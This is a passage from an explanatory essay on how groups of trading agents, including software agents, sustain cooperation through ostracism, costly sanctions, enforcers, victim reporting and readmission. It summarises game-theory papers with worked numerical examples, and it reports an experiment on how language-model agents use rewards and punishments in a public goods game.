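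In practice, honest work often fails. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, model a large population in which a joint job succeeds with probability $p$ if both partners cooperate and always fails if either defects. Agents can see how often a partner's past jobs failed, but not whose fault it was. The best the population can do is a tolerant form of contagion, in which an agent whose job fails becomes a permanent defector only with some probability. (This holds among equilibria in which two partners never settle for an outcome that both would find worse.)

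With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, their formula allows agents that stay in the market long enough to earn 99 per cent of the full-cooperation payoff if 1 per cent of honest jobs fail, 92 per cent if 10 per cent fail, and 65 per cent if 30 per cent fail. If more than 36 per cent fail, no cooperation is possible. Cooperation is also impossible, however reliable the work is, if defecting on a cooperator more than doubles an agent's payoff.

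Fixed partnerships also suffer from noise, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky find that community enforcement deteriorates faster because contagion spreads defection to agents who had no part in the original failure. They conclude that community enforcement has a comparative advantage in low-stakes dealings, where agents gain little by cheating.

Contagion can also fail in a market for services. In Pei's example of buyers and sellers, a cheated buyer has no reason to refuse the next seller, who is probably honest. The first section's buyer of cleaned data gains 3 from an honest seller and loses 2 to a dishonest one, so it does better to keep buying unless it thinks more than 60 per cent of sellers cheat. Pei describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz in which cheated buyers wait until a fixed later date to start punishing, when each can assume that many others have been cheated too. This works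 only in a large community with very patient agents.

### When a group will expel a useful member

If agents know who the culprit is, they can refuse to deal with it and go on cooperating with each other. But they lose whatever it would have contributed. Suppose five agents keep a shared list of fraudulent sellers. Each spends 1 a week checking sellers, and its work is worth 0.5 to every member, itself included. If all five do their share, each earns $2.5 - 1 = 1.5$. A member that does no checking saves 1 and loses 0.5, so it gains 0.5. If the other four expel it, they earn only $2 - 1 = 1$ each. The culprit can therefore argue that everyone will be better off if they let it stay and it does its share from now on.

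Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, work out when a group of self-interested members would reject this argument. Each round of their model starts with a vote, and a single vote is enough to expel a member for one round. The remaining members then decide whether to work. Under the proposed strategy, everyone works until the last round and votes to expel anyone who shirked in the round before, failed to vote against a shirker, or voted against an innocent member.

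Nobody works in the last round, so the others lose nothing by expelling a member then and are willing to do it. The prospect of expulsion keeps everyone working in the round before. In earlier rounds, the group does lose something by expelling a member. But a lenient member can't save the culprit, since one vote from anybody else is enough to expel it, and the lenient member would itself be expelled in the next round. The known last round makes the threat believable here, although it destroyed cooperation in the donation game.

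The argument holds only if members are patient and lose more from exclusion (in the example, more than 1 a week) than they save by shirking. Group size must also make no difference when nobody works. Otherwise members would want to keep the culprit even in the last round.

In the last vote, members neither gain nor lose by expelling a shirker. If voting left them even slightly worse off, they would not vote, and the whole chain of threats would collapse. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen avoid this problem by assuming that members have "a little morality", a small satisfaction in punishing wrongdoers. The assumption also rules out the other equilibrium of their game, in which everyone shirks and nobody votes. A developer could give an agent such a preference, but an owner who cares only about profit would have no reason to want it.

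### Who punishes those who do not punish

Many sanctions have a direct cost to the agent that imposes them, which might first have to gather evidence or pay an arbitrator. If Carol pays 1 to make Ann lose 3, this may deter Ann from cheating again, but Dave benefits as much as Carol does and pays nothing. An agent like Dave, which cooperates but leaves the punishing to others, is called a second-order free-rider. Carol could punish Dave as well, but that would cost her more, and somebody would then have to punish the agents that didn't punish Dave. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen avoid this regress by applying one penalty to every breach, including a failure to punish, but this works only because voting is free in their model.

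Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2017), in *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations*, compare exclusion with fines when both are costly. Their agents play a public goods game, in which each member of a group can pay into a common pool that is multiplied and shared equally among all members, whether or not they paid. Some agents fine those who did not pay, and others exclude them from sharing the pool. Both kinds of agent can either act alone and pay for each offender, or pay a fixed fee in advance to a common institution.

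Exclusion offsets part of its own cost because it leaves fewer members to share the pool. Suppose that only one member of a group of five pays in, and that its payment of 1 becomes 3 in the pool. If it excludes the other four, it keeps all 3 and makes a profit as long as each exclusion costs less than 0.5. If it fines them instead, it gets back only 0.6 and also bears the cost of four fines, so it makes a loss.

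When nobody sanctions second-order free-riders, agents that exclude on their own do best. In a population of 100 where agents reliably copy the better strategy, Liu and colleagues' formulas give them a long-run share of about 56 per cent, and individual punishers 42 per cent. When second-order free-riders are sanctioned as well, agents that exclude through the institution take over completely. They shut out everyone who has not paid the institution's fee, including individual punishers, which give up some of their own payoff to punish cheats.

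In this model, any agents can end up in the same group. On a network, punishing falls to neighbours, who may not know enough to do it. Suppose Carol goes on dealing with Ann after Ann cheats Bob. If Dave is Carol's neighbour but not Ann's, he may not know whether Carol is being lenient or never heard about the fraud. If he punishes her, he may punish an innocent agent. If he doesn't, any agent can avoid the burden of punishing by claiming not to have known.

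### When specialised enforcers do better

A population can also give the job of punishing to particular agents. *Sustaining Cooperation*, by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, studies a group of producers, who benefit each other by contributing, and enforcers, who contribute nothing but can punish producers. Enforcers also benefit from producers' contributions, as a marketplace operator would if it earned a fee on every trade. Enforcers take a loss when they punish, so they need a reason to do it.

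In the equilibrium that Acemoglu and Wolitzky propose, an enforcer punishes a producer once for each offence, and everybody then goes back to cooperating. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers stop contributing permanently. This threat gives enforcers a reason to punish.

The threat of losing others' cooperation can motivate a larger sacrifice when an agent makes it only once than when it must repeat it every round. Suppose each agent gains 10 per round from the others' cooperation, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that lost all cooperation from the next round onwards would lose $10 \times 0.9/0.1 = 90$. A producer that stops contributing saves its contribution in that round and every later one, so the threat of losing 90 can sustain contributions of at most 9 per round. An enforcer bears the loss from punishing only once, so it would accept a loss of up to 90 to keep cooperation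 going.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that it can be counterproductive for producers to withdraw their cooperation after an offence when an enforcer also punishes the culprit. The enforcer punishes only because it expects to benefit from cooperation afterwards, so it has less reason to punish if cooperation falls after every offence. When everyone can see everything and each unit the enforcer gives up takes at least one unit from the culprit, the best arrangement leaves punishment entirely to the enforcer. If punishment is less effective than that, adding some community enforcement may be better. Where the group can exclude a single member, this takes the form of ostracism.

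Very weak enforcers would be more useful to the group as producers. With four producers and a discount factor of 0.9, the group is certainly better off without an enforcer if each unit it spends takes less than about 0.02 units from the culprit. Enforcers become more worthwhile as the group grows or its members become more patient.

Enforcers also make accidental collapse less likely. Under contagion, one mistaken defection is enough to start a collapse. With an enforcer, the producer has to defect by mistake and the enforcer has to fail to respond. If each happens independently 1 per cent of the time, the chance of collapse falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

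Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend the comparison to networks in which agents see their own dealings and perhaps some of those between others. News that an enforcer has failed to punish spreads more slowly than news of an ordinary defection, because an agent must see both the offence and the lack of punishment. Producers are therefore less able to discipline enforcers. Enforcers still support more cooperation than contagion does if their punishments are effective enough, or if agents are patient and enforcers can punish as severely as they need to. If agents can see what happened in their current partner's last dealing, the equilibrium with enforcers can support as much cooperation as it would if everyone saw everything, provided that the level of cooperation is high enough to begin with.

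Real enforcers might also use their power to take from producers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge this danger and regard it as similar to the problem of getting enforcers to punish by the right amount. An operator that can seize an agent's deposit would pose the same danger.

### How language-model agents use costly sanctions

The theory assumes that agents work out which actions benefit them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models do in a public goods game, based on an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006. Seven agents play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent joins one of two groups, only one of which allows sanctions. It then decides how many of its 20 tokens to put in the group's pool, which is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. With all seven agents in one group, a contributor gets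 back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it puts in.

In the group with sanctions, members can spend up to 20 more tokens on each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment takes three from the recipient. An agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone cooperates fully and 40 if nobody contributes. The agents cannot talk to each other, and their labels change every round, so they can react to a low contribution but cannot track an offender across rounds.

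| Agents | Average contribution (of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per 100 rewards | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 166 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 6 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 5 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 88 | 37.0 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 60 | 39.8 |

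Llama agents contributed as much as people did and nearly always joined the group with sanctions, but they almost never punished. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the reverse. This matters because a threat of punishment costs nothing once everyone cooperates, whereas agents must keep paying for rewards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence.

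Llama agents contributed more than GPT-4o agents but ended up with fewer tokens. Each punishment destroys four tokens, including the one the punisher spends, while a reward only moves a token from one agent to another. The few punishments by Llama agents therefore probably explain the gap. The o3-mini agents at high effort punished more, relative to rewards, than any other model's agents, and earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished, though that result comes from a single run.

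The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than the others. In o1-mini's groups, 69 per cent of contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. One of its agents explained that without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. This is correct in this game, but the agents could have joined the group with sanctions and mostly didn't. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the rules and the prompt for Llama and o1-mini, the contrast between the two models largely remained.

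All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and every model in the experiment is at least a year and a half old, so these results are weak evidence of how current agents would behave. Each group also seems to have consisted of copies of one model. Llama agents met hardly any cheats, so the experiment didn't really test their reluctance to punish. An open market would mix agents like Llama's with agents like o1-mini's, and it is unclear whether the cooperative ones would pay to punish the others or continue rewarding each other.

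### Enforcing harmful norms

Any of these sanctions can enforce a harmful norm. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen give an example with six agents and two rounds, in which each agent earns 25 per round if all follow a harmful custom and 100 if all adopt a better practice. Without ostracism, every agent would choose the better practice in both rounds and earn 200. But suppose the group expels anyone who breaks the custom in the first round, and an expelled agent loses 150. An agent that follows the custom earns 25 and then 100, because nobody enforces the custom in the last round. An agent that breaks it alone earns 40 and then loses 150. All six therefore follow the custom, and each ends up 75 worse off than without ostracism. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's examples of such customs include refusing to hire black workers and paying a customary wage instead of the market one.

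A cartel could use the same threat to keep its members from cutting prices. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen think their model does not usually fit this case, because sellers generally can't expel a rival from the market. If they could, they would want to expel it even when it had not cut its prices. They make an exception for markets where sellers need a certificate from a body that the sellers control. Selling agents that ran the registry where buyers look for services would be in much the same position, since they could remove any agent that undercut them.

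## Ostracism and the victim's reason to stay silent

Ostracism works only if someone names the culprit, and at first only the victim can. Ali and Miller find that if exclusion is permanent, a self-interested victim does better to stay silent whenever the job is bigger than two partners could protect without outside help. Permanent ostracism therefore protects only the jobs that bilateral enforcement would protect anyway.

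### Three agents and three ceilings

Ann, Bob and Carol trade in pairs, as in the first section, with each pair meeting about once a week ($\lambda = 1$) and a discount rate $r$ of 0.1. Only the two partners know when they met and what happened. A meeting has three stages:

1. The partners report to each other on past dealings. Chance decides who speaks first.
2. Each proposes how much effort both should put in, and the lower figure counts.
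3. Both decide at the same moment whether to put it in.

An agent that makes an effort of $a$ loses $a^2$, and its partner gains $a + a^2$. The payoffs are the same as in the first section, with effort in place of the stake. Each partner earns $a$ if both make the effort, and cheating brings an extra $a^2$.

Reports in this model are evidentiary, meaning that an agent can choose which of the dealings it took part in or heard about to report, but can't alter or invent any. If agents kept logs signed by both partners, their reports would be of this kind.

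In the first section, these numbers gave ceilings on effort of $\lambda/r = 10$ under bilateral enforcement and $2\lambda/r = 20$ if everyone learns of a defection. The higher ceiling applies here if reports are automatic, meaning every agent must hand over its full record at each meeting. Bob and Carol would go on working together after excluding Ann, but only at an effort of 10, because each would have one partner left to lose. In their online appendix, Ali and Miller prove that when reports are automatic, no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates does better than permanent ostracism.

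If agents choose what to report, Ann may meet Carol before Bob does, say nothing, and cheat her too. The probability that Carol has met neither of them by time $t$ is $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The chance of a second victim is therefore worth $\lambda/(r + 2\lambda)$, or about 0.48, times what Ann would get from cheating Carol on the spot. By cooperating with both partners, she would earn $a$ today and $2\lambda a/r$ later, so she stays honest when

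$$\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{r + 2\lambda}\right)(a + a^2) \le a + \frac{2\lambda}{r}a, \quad \text{or} \quad a \le \frac{r + 4\lambda}{r + 3\lambda} \cdot \frac{\lambda}{r} \approx 13.2.$$

This is still about a third more than bilateral enforcement supports, but the calculation assumes that Bob will tell Carol when they next meet.

### What Bob gains by hiding the offence

Suppose everyone has been working at 13.2 and Ann has just cheated Bob. Bob meets Carol, who speaks first and mentions nothing against Ann.

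If Bob shows Carol the record, both of them exclude Ann for good. Each then has one partner left, and neither can trust the other with more than 10. Bob earns 10 today and can expect another 100 from later meetings, for a total of 110.

If Bob leaves the incident out, Carol still believes he has two partners to lose, so she puts in 13.2. He can then cheat her and get $13.2 + 13.2^2$, or about 188 using the unrounded contribution. He will earn nothing from her afterwards, but he is still 78 better off than if he had told the truth.

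Bob will be truthful only if $a + a^2 \le 110$, which means the effort $a$ can be at most 10. Each pair could have stayed honest at that level without any reports.

Bob is willing to punish Ann, and in this model he has no reprisal to fear. But Ann helped to keep him honest, because if he had cheated Carol, he would have lost Ann's trade as well as Carol's. Without Ann's trade he has less to lose, and reporting her would reveal this to Carol. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, recipients could report honestly without losing anything because their reports did not change how later partners treated them.

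Under contagion, a patient victim may be tempted to keep cooperating, whereas under ostracism Bob wants to defect at once, before Carol learns how little he has to lose. In this example, contagion deters Ann better than permanent ostracism does. Ali and Miller give a formula for the highest effort contagion can sustain among three agents, which again comes to 13.2. Contagion works because it calls for Bob to cheat Carol, which he already wants to do.

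### The general result

Theorem 1 extends this to any population of three or more agents. In every permanent ostracism equilibrium, no agent can expect to earn more than it would under bilateral enforcement. Ali and Miller define permanent ostracism to mean that agents that know nothing against each other tell each other everything and cooperate, and that they never again cooperate with an agent they know to have cheated. The definition is broad enough to let the size of the job change over time, depend on what the partners report, or be random.

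The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that Bob and Carol, after exchanging honest reports, would work at an effort above 10.

1. Imagine the same meeting with one difference. Since the last dealing in Bob's report, every agent except Carol has cheated him.
2. Carol speaks first, and her report is the same as before.
3. If Bob reveals everything, he and Carol have only each other left. They can work at 10 at most, which is worth no more than 110 to him.
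4. If Bob leaves out the recent dealings, Carol hears exactly what she would have heard had they never happened. She works at more than 10, and Bob gets more than 110 by cheating her.

Bob would therefore conceal what happened, which contradicts the assumption that innocent agents report honestly.

The argument also holds in networks where some agents never trade with each other, or where some pairs meet more often than others. Each pair can still cooperate only up to the level it could sustain alone. In the first section's example of 200 partners who each meet Ann once in a hundred weeks, voluntary reports therefore lower the ceiling on cooperation from 20 back to 0.1.

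Partners can also adjust the size of the job, which matters because the result would be trivial if the size were fixed. Either the last two innocent agents could not sustain a job of that size, and permanent ostracism would break down, or any pair could sustain it without help from third parties. Bob and Carol can scale down to 10 after excluding Ann, so the only obstacle in the theorem is Bob's reluctance to report.

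With three agents, a single act of cheating creates the situation in the proof. In a larger population, almost everyone would have to cheat the same victim in quick succession. The theorem covers this unlikely case because an equilibrium must hold after every possible history.

If only Ann has cheated Bob in a group of eleven agents that each work at 15, Bob has nine partners left and can expect 1,365 if he stays honest. If he cheats Carol, and then every agent he reaches before Carol can warn it, he can expect about 1,154. So he has no reason to cheat Carol, and no reason to hide what Ann did if the others would continue at 15 without her. By the same calculation, cheating has the higher expected payoff only once seven of the eleven have cheated.

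A group might therefore avoid the limit if it ostracised individual cheats but stopped cooperating altogether once most members had cheated. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, concede that permanent ostracism takes its principle to an extreme, and that innocent agents might stop trading with each other after several exclusions. The theorem is a serious problem for small groups, but in large groups it rules out only one strict norm, and similar norms might still work.

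### Changing the assumptions

The limit would still hold if reports were cheap talk, because Bob could then lie about Ann's offence as well as leave it out. Ali and Miller chose evidentiary reports to set aside disputes in which the victim and the cheat accuse each other and want a third party to believe different things. In their model, Bob and Ann both want Carol to believe that nothing happened.

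The order of speaking matters more. If Bob and Carol speak at the same moment, Bob can't tell whether Carol already knows about Ann. He would report Ann if he were convinced that she had probably cheated Carol too, and that Carol would cut her work with him to almost nothing if only one of them reported it. Ali and Miller consider such a belief implausible so soon after an offence. They prove that the limit returns if agents that trust each other always work at the bilateral level or above, and a victim allows for a real chance that its partner has heard nothing.

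Giving the agents more opportunities to talk would change nothing, since Bob can already expose Ann and chooses not to. Simultaneous public announcements can support honesty, but not reliably. Suppose Ann and Bob must each broadcast to everyone at the same time, straight after they deal. Neither loses anything by revealing Ann's offence if the other is going to reveal it anyway, so honesty is an equilibrium, and it supports as much cooperation as full public information would. But both would prefer that neither revealed it, and Ali and Miller point out that they will both hide the offence if revealing evidence is even slightly burdensome, or if one announces before the other.

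The model also lets meetings take place at any instant. If time came in rounds, agents could do a little better than bilateral enforcement by demanding fresh proof of good conduct. For example, Ann and Bob might work above the bilateral level only when one of them can show a successful dealing with Carol from the previous round. An agent whose partner has just cheated it has no such proof, so it gains nothing by hiding the offence. But fresh proof is rare when rounds are short. If each pair meets about once a week, Ann and Bob would have it at about 23 per cent of their meetings if rounds last a day and about 1 per cent if they last an hour. Ali and Miller show that the advantage over bilateral enforcement disappears as rounds get shorter.

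An arbitrator or marketplace operator with the power to punish would not remove the problem either if it relied on victims to come forward. Ali and Miller note that one still has to ask when a victim would tell an adjudicator the truth.

The remaining assumption is that exclusion is permanent, and the agents could change that just by adopting a different norm. If Ann will eventually return, Bob again has her future trade to lose. In a large or patient enough group, temporary exclusion can do better than bilateral enforcement.

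### Records that make silence suspicious

Bob can hide Ann's offence only because Carol doesn't know that he met Ann. Suppose all meeting times are public and reports are still evidentiary. Carol sees that Bob and Ann met on Tuesday, and she asks Bob for the log. If the job had gone well, he would have shown it to her. If he refuses, she can infer that something went wrong and stop trusting him, so Bob does better to produce the log.

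Agents with good news disclose it, so others take silence as bad news. Economists call this unravelling. Ann is in the same position as Bob, so she can't reach Carol first and pretend that nothing happened. According to Ali and Miller, permanent ostracism works again under these conditions. In the example, the ceiling should return to 20.

Agents could do this without publishing the content of their dealings. Ali and Miller credit an anonymous referee with the idea that two agents could sign and time-stamp a statement that they intend to deal, and send it to a public repository before they start. The statement contains nothing about the outcome, but neither agent can later deny that they met.

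The agents must also be able to prove what happened at the meeting. If they can prove only that it took place, Ann and Bob will both tell Carol that they each did their part. This lets Ann avoid exclusion and lets Bob cheat Carol at the higher effort.

Ali and Miller do not write about software agents, so the following is an inference from their model. A payment on a public blockchain proves that two addresses dealt with each other and when, but not that the database came back clean. For jobs in which both sides can cheat, a payment record would therefore leave the victim free to hide the offence. The agents would also need a signed record of the work that a third party could check. They would have to refuse jobs outside the repository, or victims could hide offences again. They would have good reason to refuse, because without the repository they could trust a partner only up to the bilateral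 limit.

### Paying the victim to speak

Carol could also pay Bob for his evidence. At an effort of 13.2, Bob gives up 78 by telling the truth, so 78 would be enough to persuade him. Carol's cooperation with Bob is worth 110 to her even after Ann's exclusion, so she can afford the payment and would be willing to make it if Bob would otherwise stop working with her.

Ali and Miller show that such a reward can't exceed what the two remaining partners could sustain between themselves. Carol will give up at most 110 to keep Bob, so he can get at most 220 by telling the truth. He is honest as long as $a + a^2 \le 220$, which raises the limit on effort from 10 to about 14.3.

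With three agents, the reward limit of 14.3 has no effect, since Ann's own temptation already limits effort to 13.2. But under permanent ostracism the reward limit stays at 14.3 however many agents there are, because it comes from the case where Carol is Bob's only remaining innocent partner. If reports were automatic, the limit on effort would rise by 10 with each additional partner. Ali and Miller could not establish whether temporary exclusion would, in general, allow more effort than the reward limit does.

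An outside body such as a marketplace operator could presumably offer more than Carol can. But it would then have to verify the evidence, since a large reward would also attract agents that had suffered no harm.

### When only one side can cheat

In the examples so far, both partners can cheat, but in a market, whether both can cheat depends on who moves first. The 2022 paper models buyers and sellers that meet to trade and also talk with others on their own side of the market. A buyer pays a price $p$ for work worth $q$ to it, which costs the seller $c(q)$. If payment and delivery happen at the same time, the buyer can withhold the money and the seller can withhold the work. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism then supports no more trade than each pair could sustain alone, for the same reason as before.

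If the buyer pays first, it can't gain by cheating, because a seller that receives too little will deliver nothing. The seller therefore does not care how many other partners the buyer has to lose. It treats the buyer the same whatever the buyer reports about others, so the buyer loses nothing by exposing a cheat. Ali and Miller prove that permanent ostracism then supports as much trade as it would if everyone had to tell the truth, even if reports are cheap talk.

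Suppose there are ten buyers, a given buyer and seller meet about once in ten weeks, and the discount rate is still 0.1. The paper's formulas then give the highest cost, as a share of the work's value to the buyer, at which a seller still delivers:

| Who can gain by cheating | Reports | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | With or without | 25% |
| Only the seller | None | 50% |
| Only the seller | Everyone hears at once | 91% |

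Reports take time to spread, so the true figure with reports would be between 50 and 91 per cent. The last two rows also assume the seller charges the full value of its work. At a lower price, it would have less to lose by cheating.

Prepayment put the buyer at risk in the data-cleaning deal, but it helps with reporting. A buyer that has already paid has no opportunity to cheat, so it has nothing to gain by misleading other buyers. This suggests that the payment protocol x402 also helps with reporting, because the buyer pays before delivery.

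The reverse order also works. If sellers deliver first, only buyers can gain by cheating, and sellers can report on them honestly. Outside enforcement can also prevent one side from cheating. Ali and Miller mention franchise contracts, which set out the franchisee's obligations in detail but hardly bind the franchisor. Escrow would probably have a similar effect if it secured the buyer's payment and released it on delivery. But a buyer who could block the release with an unfounded complaint would still be able to cheat.

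Ali and Miller find the same pattern in several existing markets. Before eBay buyers paid through PayPal, both sides could cheat, and their reviews of each other were unreliable. Once PayPal could secure the payment, buyers no longer needed to be rated, and eBay now relies on buyers' ratings of sellers, which affect what sellers earn. Equipment manufacturers could take a supplier's innovation without legal consequences, while detailed contracts bound the suppliers. One manufacturer set up a council where its suppliers could exchange information. The preprint of *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2020) also discusses Airbnb, which still has the two-sided problem. Hosts can misdescribe a flat and guests can cheat too, so both may have strategic reasons not to report each other.

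These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The poor reviews on early eBay, for instance, could also have come from users' fear of bad ratings in return.

Even with prepayment, a buyer is indifferent between reporting and staying silent, so a small expense or inconvenience in reporting, or the prospect of retaliation by the seller, would be enough to keep the buyer silent. Ali and Miller suggest rewarding buyers for reports or hiding from the seller which buyer reported it. They also warn that a buyer could extort a seller by threatening to call it a cheat. Competing sellers may be poor witnesses against each other, since each could gain from a rival's exclusion. The market can then rely on buyers' reports alone, but news spreads more slowly and the market supports less trade.

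The result also fails if the same agents both buy and sell. A buyer that knows others have cheated can gain by hiding it, because it can cheat the next time it sells. This may be a serious limitation for software agents, although Ali and Miller do not apply their model to them. The data-cleaning agent might hire other agents to translate column names or check addresses, and sell the finished work to its own customers. If one of those suppliers cheated it, it would be in much the same position as Bob, even though it had paid in advance.

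## Forgiveness: when an excluded agent is readmitted

If the group readmits Ann after a time, Bob again stands to lose her future trade, so he has a reason to report her truthfully. Readmission also helps when the group has excluded an honest agent by mistake, which is bound to happen if reports contain errors.

### How readmission keeps victims truthful

Ali and Miller prove in their Theorem 2 that temporary ostracism can earn a group of $n$ agents strictly more than permanent ostracism if

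$$r < 2\lambda(n-3).$$

With each pair meeting once a week and a discount rate of 0.1, four agents are enough. If each pair meets only once in a hundred weeks, the group needs at least nine. The equilibrium that proves the theorem has four rules:

1. Every agent has its own public clock, which rings at random moments. When Ann's clock rings, everyone treats her as innocent again.
2. Until then, any agent that knows of her offence refuses to work for her.
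3. Only her first victim, Bob, spreads the news. If Ann then cheats Carol too, she shows Carol the record of what she did to Bob, so Carol knows that she was not the first and says nothing to others.
4. Innocent agents always work with each other at the same effort, however many others are guilty.

Under the fourth rule, Carol will put in the same effort whatever Bob tells her, so he loses nothing by reporting Ann. The third rule makes Ann's behaviour easy to predict. Once she has cheated Bob, nothing she does to anyone else can slow the spread of the news, so she cheats everybody she meets until her clock rings. Agents need hard evidence only when Ann names her first victim. Without it, she could keep Bob quiet by telling him about an invented earlier victim.

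We still have to show that Bob will not cheat Carol. The hardest case is again when everyone else is guilty. Take a group of eleven in which only Bob and Carol are still innocent and each clock rings on average once in 80 weeks. At an effort of 10, permanent exclusion would leave Bob with 110 whether he cheated or not. With the clocks, he can expect about 179 if he stays honest and 115 if he cheats. Both figures count only what he gets before his own clock next rings, because his record is clean after that either way. He gets more by staying honest because the nine guilty agents will return one by one, and he can work with them only if he is innocent himself.

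Bob's incentive to comply is therefore stronger than it needs to be at an effort of 10, so the group can ask for more. Ali and Miller's conditions, applied to every possible number of guilty agents, allow an effort of about 16.1 in this group. In a group of four, even the best choice of clock raises the limit only from 10 to about 10.6. The threat to Ann hardly weakens, because she cares little about the distant future. Her loss from an absence of 80 weeks on average is 89 per cent of her loss from a permanent one.

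The clocks must be independent. If everybody were readmitted on a single clock, the others would never be back while Bob was still out. He could cheat Carol and wait for the amnesty to readmit him with the rest. With an amnesty every 80 weeks on average, the last two innocent agents could sustain an effort of only $\lambda/(r + 1/80) \approx 8.9$, which is less than they could sustain with no forgiveness. Ellison's general amnesty made contagion workable, but Ali and Miller show that it gives their own construction no advantage over bilateral enforcement.

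### How long to exclude an agent that may be innocent

Ali and Miller's agents never misread what a partner did. If 1 per cent of honest dealings instead ended in a report of cheating, perhaps because a file arrived corrupted, an honest agent's chance of getting through 100 dealings without such a report would be $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Permanent exclusion would therefore remove about 63 per cent of honest agents within 100 dealings, and nearly all of them within 500.

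A shorter exclusion lets them back but deters less. Let $v$ be the value of one round of cooperation, $\delta$ the discount factor and $L$ the number of rounds that an exclusion lasts. An agent that gains $g$ by cheating now loses $v$ in each of the next $L$ rounds, so exclusion deters it if

$$g \le v(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^L) = v\,\frac{\delta - \delta^{L+1}}{1-\delta}.$$

An honest agent works for 100 rounds on average before a false report, then sits out $L$ rounds, so it spends a share $L/(100+L)$ of its time outside. With $v = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$, the trade-off looks like this:

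| Length of exclusion | Largest gain it deters | Time honest agents spend excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 1.7 | 2% |
| 5 rounds | 3.7 | 5% |
| 10 rounds | 5.9 | 9% |
| 20 rounds | 7.9 | 17% |
| Permanent | 9.0 | All of it, after the first false report |

Excluding an agent for 20 rounds achieves 88 per cent of what permanent exclusion does. False reports also weaken the threat of exclusion, because an agent that may soon be excluded anyway has less to lose by cheating. Allowing for this lowers the limits to about 3.5 for 5 rounds, 7.3 for 20 rounds and 8.2 for permanent exclusion.

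How long an exclusion should last depends on the seller's margin. The data-cleaning agent saves 1 by cheating. At a price of 2, it earns 1 on each honest job, and two rounds of exclusion are enough to deter it. At a price of 1.25, it earns only 0.25 a job, and the group has to exclude it for six rounds. At 1.10, even permanent exclusion doesn't deter it with this discount factor. A group that sets one length of exclusion for all trades will therefore punish some honest agents for longer than necessary and exclude some cheats too briefly to deter them.

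### What failed jobs cost a community

A group can also let some failed jobs go unpunished. Under tolerant contagion, these are chosen at random. Fudenberg and Wolitzky suggest that agents could instead punish only after a set number of failures, and expect this to work about equally well if agents stay in the market for a long time.

They also calculate what two agents could earn if they dealt only with each other. If honest jobs succeed with probability $p$, and cheating raises an agent's payoff by a fraction $g$, the partners can keep at most

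$$1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,g$$

of the full-cooperation payoff. With $b = 5$ and $c = 1$, $g$ is 0.25, and the formulas for partnerships and communities give the following shares:

| Honest jobs that fail | Fixed partnership | Community with tolerant contagion | Community whose members can refuse to deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 97% | 92% | 95% |
| 30% | 89% | 65% | 80% |
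| 40% | 83% | 0% | 69% |

Tolerant contagion does worst because it also reaches agents that had no part in the original failure. The damage stops spreading if agents can refuse to deal and their refusals are not recorded as failures. The community still does worse than a partnership because a job goes ahead only if both agents are in good standing. When 30 per cent of jobs fail, both are in good standing in $0.89 \times 0.89$, or about 80 per cent, of meetings. Unreliable work is therefore a strong reason to prefer ostracism to contagion, and also a reason to keep a regular supplier where one is available.

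Nobody with a bad record ever returns in these versions, and the community survives only because new agents replace old ones. Fudenberg and Wolitzky describe another version in which agents can regain good standing. Agents in good standing still work with those in bad standing, and a successful job may restore the culprit's reputation. Only two agents that are both in bad standing refuse to work with each other. If the gain from cheating is small enough, the community does as well as a fixed partnership. But Fudenberg and Wolitzky consider this arrangement fragile, because two agents in bad standing would both be better off cooperating, and a bad reputation would then carry no penalty.

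### Waiting, restitution and repentance

The simplest rule is to readmit an excluded agent after a waiting period. The agent does not have to provide evidence, and no one has to agree on what it owes, but the victim gets nothing until the agent returns.

Under restitution, the culprit must work while its partner does nothing before it is readmitted. Ali and Miller construct an equilibrium for three agents in which Ann, the culprit, loses exactly as much through restitution as she gains by being forgiven. Suppose that after readmission she and Bob would again work at an effort of 13.2, which would make their future meetings worth about 132 to her. Working alone at an effort of 11.5 lowers her payoff by $11.5^2 \approx 132$, so readmission leaves her no better off than exclusion would. The punishment therefore deters Ann as much as a permanent one, while Bob can expect to benefit from both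 her restitution and her later trade. The three agents can sustain at least as much effort as under contagion, and no other equilibrium with steady cooperation does better.

Ali and Miller could not readily extend restitution to four or more agents, because not every member of a larger group knows who is guilty. A culprit might offer restitution to an agent that has never heard of the offence. In *Seeking Relationship Support*, Miller and Tan (2021) also use restitution, and guilty agents keep working in the network while they compensate innocent partners.

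Lippert and Spagnolo (2011), in *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, study networks in which the stakes are fixed and partners meet at set times. Ali and Miller credit them with a norm called multilateral repentance, under which punishment is temporary and innocent agents keep cooperating with each other throughout. Lippert and Spagnolo find that contagion does badly in their networks because it hinders the flow of information, which delays punishment. This fits the three-agent example, where contagion requires Bob to cheat Carol instead of warning her.

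### Repeat offences

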